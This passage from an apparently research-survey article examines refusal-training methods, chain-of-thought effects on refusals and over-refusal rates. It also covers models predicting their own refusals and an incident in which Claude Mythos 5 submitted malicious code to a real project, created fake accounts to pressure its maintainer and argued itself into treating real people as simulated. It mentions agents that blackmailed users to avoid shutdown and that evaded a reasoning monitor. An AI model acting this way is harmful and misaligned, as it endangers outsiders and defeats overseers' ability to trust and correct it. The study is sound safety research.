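| | RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 0.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 70.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 |
| | SafePath | 30.7 | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| | STAR-1 | 39.2 | 49.8 | 0.3 |
| | RAPO | 17.7 | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | None | 47.3 | 38.5 | 0.4 |
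| | SafePath | 31.9 | 71.9 | −0.1 |
| | STAR-1 | 35.8 | 45.3 | 0.5 |
| | RAPO | 55.4 | 53.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 26.5 | 44.9 | 0.8 |
| | SafePath | 22.5 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| | STAR-1 | 71.7 | 14.8 | 0.5 |
| | RAPO | 44.0 | 67.5 | −0.3 |

No method lowered both error rates for any model. The researchers conclude that the defences mostly redistribute refusals between harmful and benign requests. This fits SafePath on GPT-OSS and STAR-1 on Olmo well, since d′ hardly changed for either.

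A method can improve discrimination without lowering both error rates, because it may also make the model much more inclined to refuse. Requiring both rates to fall is therefore too pessimistic a test for some of the other results. After RAPO, Olmo refused 82% of harmful requests and 50% of benign ones. If the training had only made Olmo more inclined to refuse, it would have refused about 60% of harmful requests at that false refusal rate. By the same calculation, SafePath would have raised Olmo's refusals of harmful requests to 59%, but they reached 69%. RAPO had an advantage in this test because its training data included 300 requests from WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied most of the harmful test requests.

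Methods that help one model can harm another. With SafePath, Phi-4 refused a larger share of benign requests than of harmful ones. STAR-1 nearly tripled how often GPT-OSS complied with harmful requests, perhaps by disrupting earlier safety training, as it may have done in Llama 3.1 8B. Each method kept its original training settings for every model, so better tuning might have avoided some of these failures.

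The false refusal rates are high partly because the benign requests were unusually difficult. Without any added method, GPT-OSS refused 58.1% of the hardest set but 7.9% of the XSTest questions.

The three methods that insert text also made the models reverse direction less often. With SafePath, Olmo's reversals fell from 1.43 to 0.56 per chain, and significant ones from 0.19 to 0.03. Ri and colleagues interpret this as a loss of deliberation. But a model that recognises a harmful request at once does not need to reverse, so fewer reversals are a problem only if its decisions are also poor.

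Training models on their own reasoning left the outcome as easy to predict from the first token as before. Methods that used reasoning from elsewhere, such as STAR-1, made the outcome harder to predict and largely preserved the significant reversals. This may be because more of the decision now happens in the written reasoning, or because the models became less consistent.

### Why early prediction does not make reasoning idle

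A bank clerk knows at once that a request for a stranger's passcode is improper, and writing down the reasons afterwards will rarely change the decision. Being able to predict this decision does not show that the clerk never thinks about difficult cases. Ri and colleagues accept this point and say that some requests are clear enough for a model to decide immediately.

Studies of ordinary questions support the distinction between easy and hard cases. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could identify models' final answers to exam questions that mainly require recall from the beginning of the reasoning, long before the text revealed them. The reasoning contributed more on harder tasks. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), which used difficult reasoning problems, models wrote an average of 32% to 67% of their reasoning after the last change in their predicted answer.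 Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but the answer was still changing well after the start.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared tasks that benefit from reasoning to different degrees. They gave five conventional models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social interaction is acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. A probe predicted each model's final answer from its activations just before the model began to reason.

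The probe's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen "yes" answer above a "no". The score was at least 0.99 for anachronisms and social questions, after rounding, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. For logic, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88. One would expect this if the models worked out more of their answers in writing when they needed to.

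However, reasoning can still be useful when the score is high. Gemma 2 9B had the most predictable answers of the five models on the logic questions, with a score of 0.88, but it also gained the most from reasoning, which raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The scores for refusals in the safety study were similar, at 0.84 to 0.95, so reasoning could still make a large difference to some answers there.

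A harmful request can also take several steps to recognise, as with the ROT13 message that o1 had to decode. The safety study did not group its requests by how hard the harm is to recognise. If the pattern in the logic questions carries over, the probe should be less accurate on encoded requests, and reasoning should matter more to whether the model refuses.

A decision not to act can also form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses whether to speak or stay silent. A probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a prediction from the text alone, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. So whether reasoning decides an outcome seems to depend on the task and on how the model learned it.

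*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a model's activations just before it writes an answer must contain the information needed to write it. A probe can therefore pick up this preparation without detecting a settled decision. The objection is strongest for probe results near the end of the reasoning, such as the final rise in J. It is weaker at the first token, but even there the activations could reflect the opening sentences the model is about to write, such as a remark that the request looks dangerous.

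### Changing the activations or the text

Changing a model's reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it more directly than predicting the answer does. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. Gemma 2 9B was an exception on the sport questions, where 52% changed, even though the probe had scored 0.96 on that combination. Some answers may have changed because three dots are an unusual substitute for reasoning.

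They also replaced the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer. This changed more than half of every model's answers on the anachronism questions, where the models needed reasoning least and the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly. The answers were predictable because the models' own reasoning usually agreed with their initial inclination, but different reasoning could still overturn them. Reasoning can be wrong, so a model that follows its chain of thought will sometimes make mistakes.

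The activations also influence the text. When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while a model was writing, the model often changed its answer and wrote reasons that supported the new one. In one case, the reasons included the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the stated facts were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. The same intervention seldom changed the answers of a model trained to reason, so the effect may be weaker in such models.

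*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the first reasoning token. Changing the activations along the direction found by the probe reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

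The most direct evidence about refusals comes from *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which used activation steering to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, an 8B reasoning model, comply with requests it had refused. The table shows how often this worked.

| What happened to the chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Kept as originally written | 39% |
| Removed | 70% |
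| Written again under steering | 94% |

The written reasoning did affect whether the model refused, since keeping it helped the model go on refusing despite the steering. The new chains written under steering also retained 48% of the effect after the researchers turned the steering off, so the text alone could produce much of the change.

These results fit an explanation in which the first activations make either refusal or compliance more likely, the reasoning usually builds toward that outcome, and the finished text then helps keep the answer from changing. That would explain why Ri and colleagues could predict outcomes early and why most later changes of stance had no effect. On this account, reasoning can affect a refusal even if the model has already distinguished a harmful request from a harmless one. But the steering experiment covers only one small model, and steering changes activations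 in ways that an ordinary request may not.

### Do larger models behave differently?

The safety study's main models had at most 20 billion parameters, and its evidence from Qwen3 32B was limited. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models phrase refusals, J. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including much stronger ones, on 200 harmful requests with thinking on and off. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model wrote a reply that did not comply.

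| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.0 | 61.5 |

Thinking changed the totals by at most three requests out of 200. It could still have changed more individual decisions, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out in the totals. The remaining requests were not all failures, because some replies complied only in part and the provider blocked six requests to Claude Opus 4.6 in each mode before the model could reply.

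Thinking had a larger effect on how Qwen3 32B explained its refusals. The share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% with thinking off to 8.9% with it on, while the share that appealed to ethics or harm rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. A user might conclude that the model had judged the requests more carefully with thinking on, although it refused slightly fewer of them. The other models did not show the same shift.

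Every request was harmful, so the comparison cannot show whether thinking reduced false refusals. The requests came from a standard set of harmful questions and from real conversations, and unlike those in the safety study, they were not deliberately chosen for difficulty. Stronger models may immediately recognise most such requests as harmful, which would leave little for reasoning to improve.

A simple cue to reason does not seem to help much either, at least in small models. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on different versions of the same refusals. One version had a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance" followed by the reason for refusing, and another had only the reason. They then tested the models with and without "Let's think step by step" before each request.

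The training examples mattered far more than the cue. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on the full refusals and 71% after training on the reasons alone. Adding the cue raised these figures only to 41% and 72%. Changes in the other models were also small, with some increases and some decreases, and compliance with harmful requests stayed low. These results are weak evidence about thinking modes, because a model that has learned to answer directly may write little useful reasoning even when prompted to reason.

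Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) compares how Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 respond to harmful requests. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety. Both models were tested in standard mode and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer. Opus 4.1 did slightly better in both modes, and the overall rate of harmless responses rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. This suggests that at least some of the gain came from training that did not depend on extended thinking.

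Extended thinking appears to have made false refusals more common in Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests. It refused 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1, and refused more often with extended thinking. The benign requests concerned sensitive topics, and refusals were concentrated in areas such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity, so a bank's customers would probably see fewer of them.

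Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 also had high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. When a model already handles more than 99% of a test correctly, switching thinking on or off can hardly change its score, even if reasoning decides some of the remaining cases. Testing the strongest models on disguised harmful requests and benign ones that closely resemble them, like those in the safety study, would make a difference easier to detect.

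## Does a model act on its own judgment of a request?

A check can fail because the model misjudges a request, or because it judges the request correctly but doesn't act on that judgment. Better rules and more careful reasoning may fix the first problem but do little for the second. To tell them apart, researchers ask a model for its judgment in one conversation and watch what it does in another. Judgment and behaviour mostly agree in ordinary chat, but they have differed greatly in agents.

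Suppose the bank gives its assistant access to account records and has it trace missing payments. If an employee asks the assistant whether it may open an unrelated customer's account, it will probably say no. It might still open that account two hours into a difficult search.

### Predicting a refusal

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models on 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, including fraud, weapons and hate speech. The requests covered five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, for 900 tests per model. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, so the prediction could not influence the response.

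The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last four columns sort the requests by how often the model actually refused them.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
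| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

The models predicted their behaviour well when it was consistent and much less well when it varied. Each request had three wordings, and a model in the middle columns had usually refused one or two of them, so always guessing its more common response would be right about two thirds of the time. The Claude models beat that baseline by about ten points, while the other two models barely beat it or did worse. Gondil does not regard this as a failure of self-knowledge, since a model cannot reliably predict a decision that changes with the wording.

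Llama made a different mistake, which was to predict refusal too readily. It predicted that it would refuse almost a third of the requests that it consistently answered. Its predictions still separated refusals from answers about as well as the Claude models' predictions did. The measure d′, which shows how well a model's predictions match its own refusals, whether or not those refusals were right, was 3.29 for Llama, 3.51 for Sonnet 4 and 3.25 for Sonnet 4.5.

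Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about 9.0% of the requests assigned harm level 3 (borderline) and 20.7% of those assigned level 4 ("likely harmful"). Level 3 was easier because the model actually refused only 0.3% of requests there, compared with 57% at level 4. Level 3 had twice as many requests, so these rates work out at about 27 errors at level 3 and 31 at level 4, although Gondil concludes that level 4 causes most of the errors.

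In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then answered. This could mean that it acted against its judgment, but at level 3 the prediction is more likely to be wrong than the answer, since a borderline request may well deserve an answer. The errors at level 4 are more worrying. Gondil suggests that models identify these requests as harmful but need a stronger reason to refuse than they predict. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split. It answered after predicting a refusal 45 times and refused after predicting an answer 55 times.

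### When a model's confidence is informative

A deployer could use the confidence ratings to send doubtful requests to a person, but this works only if the model is wrong more often when it is less confident. The last column below is calculated from the other figures, which are all percentages.

| Model | Predictions made with full confidence | Correct at full confidence | Correct at lower confidence |
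|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4 | 98.3 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2 | 96.4 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0 | 89.8 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1 | 76.3 | 94 |

Confidence ratings were most useful for finding Sonnet 4.5's errors, because about two thirds of them fell among the 15% of predictions that it made with less than full confidence. They were much less useful for GPT-5.2, which gave full confidence to 80% of its errors. Llama's predictions were right more often when its confidence was lower, so a bank that sent only the low-confidence predictions to staff would be checking the ones more likely to be right.

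Accuracy also varied by topic. Every model had difficulty with weapons, where 86% to 92% of predictions were correct. Gondil calls weapons consistently the hardest topic, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%) than on weapons, while the Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech. A bank that cares mainly about fraud would therefore need to test its model on fraud.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. The main analysis included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. When only full refusals counted, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%. A partial refusal may be the best reply, or it may contain the content the model was supposed to withhold, as many replies did in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Some replies counted as matching a predicted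 refusal may therefore have begun as refusals and then complied.

The test was also easy in one respect, because each request came with no earlier conversation and no task to finish, whereas an agent's judgment has to stay reliable over hundreds of steps.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring how well models can attack computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

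In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

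Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though the designers of the exercise had invented them. If it really believed this, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the decision with more information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

### Replaying the decision

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Software then replaces the earlier work with a summary, from which the agent continues. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

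Starting from each edited summary, the researchers either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and would harm a real person. When the model continued the task, another model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

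With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to reply more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still continued in three runs out of 25, down from 25 before the instruction was added. They emphasise that the instruction did not stop the attacks reliably, which is a serious failing, but the reduction is also very large. Sixteen statements about who would be harmed had no measurable effect. This suggests that a text-based check should name the forbidden action instead of supplying facts from which the model should infer that it is forbidden. With only 25 runs, the true rate of continued attacks under the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

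Two features of the replays probably made it harder than usual for the model to stop. The model started from a summary of work that already led towards the attack, so the test measures whether it would abandon a plan rather than form one. The prohibition appeared in that summary beside notes that contradicted it, whereas a deployer would normally put such a rule in the system prompt. "Continued attacking" also included preparing an attack without carrying it out.

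Most of the other models had the same inconsistency to some degree. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued even when they said, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the size of the inconsistency depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, they found a clear inconsistency only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm may lead a model to a judgment it would not have made unprompted.

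### Was the judgment ever made during the task?

The simplest explanation is that the model can judge the attack correctly but doesn't do so while it is working. Among the runs in which a model attacked, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, had a chain of thought that mentioned possible harm to real people or systems. If so, asking the model directly would produce a judgment that had played no part in the task.

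The effect of the prohibition is consistent with inattention, since the prohibition raises the question of whether to attack. The clarifications fit less well, because they were also in the text the model read before continuing, and some stated outright that the maintainer was real. An inattentive model should have noticed them at least occasionally, yet all 25 runs with 16 clarifications ended in an attack. The experiments with probes also showed that a model can register something without writing it down.

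### Did the goal outweigh the judgment?

Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model more often revised its view of the facts than acknowledged that a real person would suffer and continued anyway, as one would expect if the goal had simply outweighed the harm. They listed 15 kinds of argument for the maintainer being simulated that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. Most commonly, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

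Some of the arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that responsible designers would never direct an exercise at a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. The model did judge that attacking a stranger would be wrong, but it treated that judgment as evidence about the maintainer instead of a reason to stop. The bank's assistant would make the same mistake if it reasoned that the bank would never let it open a stranger's account, so any account it could open must be permitted.

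The researchers call this motivated reasoning for two reasons. Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All of the invalid arguments also supported the conclusion that let the task continue. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

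A further experiment complicates the idea that Mythos 5 acted against its judgment. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the task went on, Mythos 5 increasingly replied that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Its judgment was mostly correct at the start but may have changed by the time it attacked, which would explain part of the gap between its judgment and its actions. A check that runs only at the start of a task would miss this change.

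Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar reasoning in four earlier incidents. In those tests, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Their initial belief was reasonable, unlike the one Mythos 5 kept after 16 clarifications. Anthropic still found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. It separately identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

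That distinction is useful because biased beliefs and recklessness need different remedies. Better evidence might correct a biased belief if the model gives it proper weight, but a reckless model could accept the evidence and carry on. The replays show signs of both faults. Mythos 5 convinced itself that the maintainer did not exist, and in many runs models attacked without considering harm.

Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as severe as the four. The search would not count an agent that behaved just as badly inside a working simulation. Simulations have also produced other kinds of failure. In Anthropic's earlier tests of autonomous agents, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A 2026 update to those tests describes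 agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better as a result. If it thinks the people and computers around it are simulated, it may be more willing to carry out an attack because it concludes that no one can be hurt. But it may behave well if it thinks someone is testing whether it will misbehave.

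The first suspicion would have been correct in the replays, which were simulations, but it was false in the original incident. In a replay, a model could therefore call the attack harmful when asked and still doubt that anyone was at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the issue in a larger set of 100 simulated security exercises, running each one two to five times per model for the main results. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise, and the researchers recorded how far the model went in attacking outsiders. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not go through with an attack.

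| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
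| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. The researchers warn that models like GPT-5.5 could attack more often where attacks are easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of context before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

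A belief that everything was simulated does not explain the results for most models. All of them except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the internet services they were using were real than that they were simulated, though many runs contained both statements at different points. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it still attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and the attacks were outside its instructions whether or not the targets existed.

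The second suspicion, that the task was an alignment test, cannot explain why Mythos 5 attacked, because it would have been a reason to hold back. Mythos 5 also raised it in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it far more often, which makes their low attack rates hard to interpret. They may have learned to act on their judgment, or they may have recognised what the researchers were looking for. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The AISI researchers consider the question open.

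For Mythos 5, the best supported of the three explanations seems to be that the goal distorted the model's judgment. This explains the one-sided arguments, the growing belief that the maintainer was simulated, and the failure of the clarifications. The other two explanations may also apply, since many attacks contained no written thought about harm, and the motivated reasoning drew on doubts about what was real.

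Models predict their refusals well in chat but behave inconsistently as agents. One possible explanation is Järviniemi and colleagues' suggestion that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A question about whether an attack is harmful resembles the requests on which developers train refusals, whereas the two-hundredth step of a security exercise does not. However, the two sets of experiments used different models and measured different things, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the task.

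The model's distorted judgment also affects anyone who reads its chain of thought. In one of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as acceptable. A separate judge avoids this problem only if it assesses the action using evidence the agent didn't write. If the judge is given the agent's summary, which describes the maintainer as a "persona", it starts from the same mistake.
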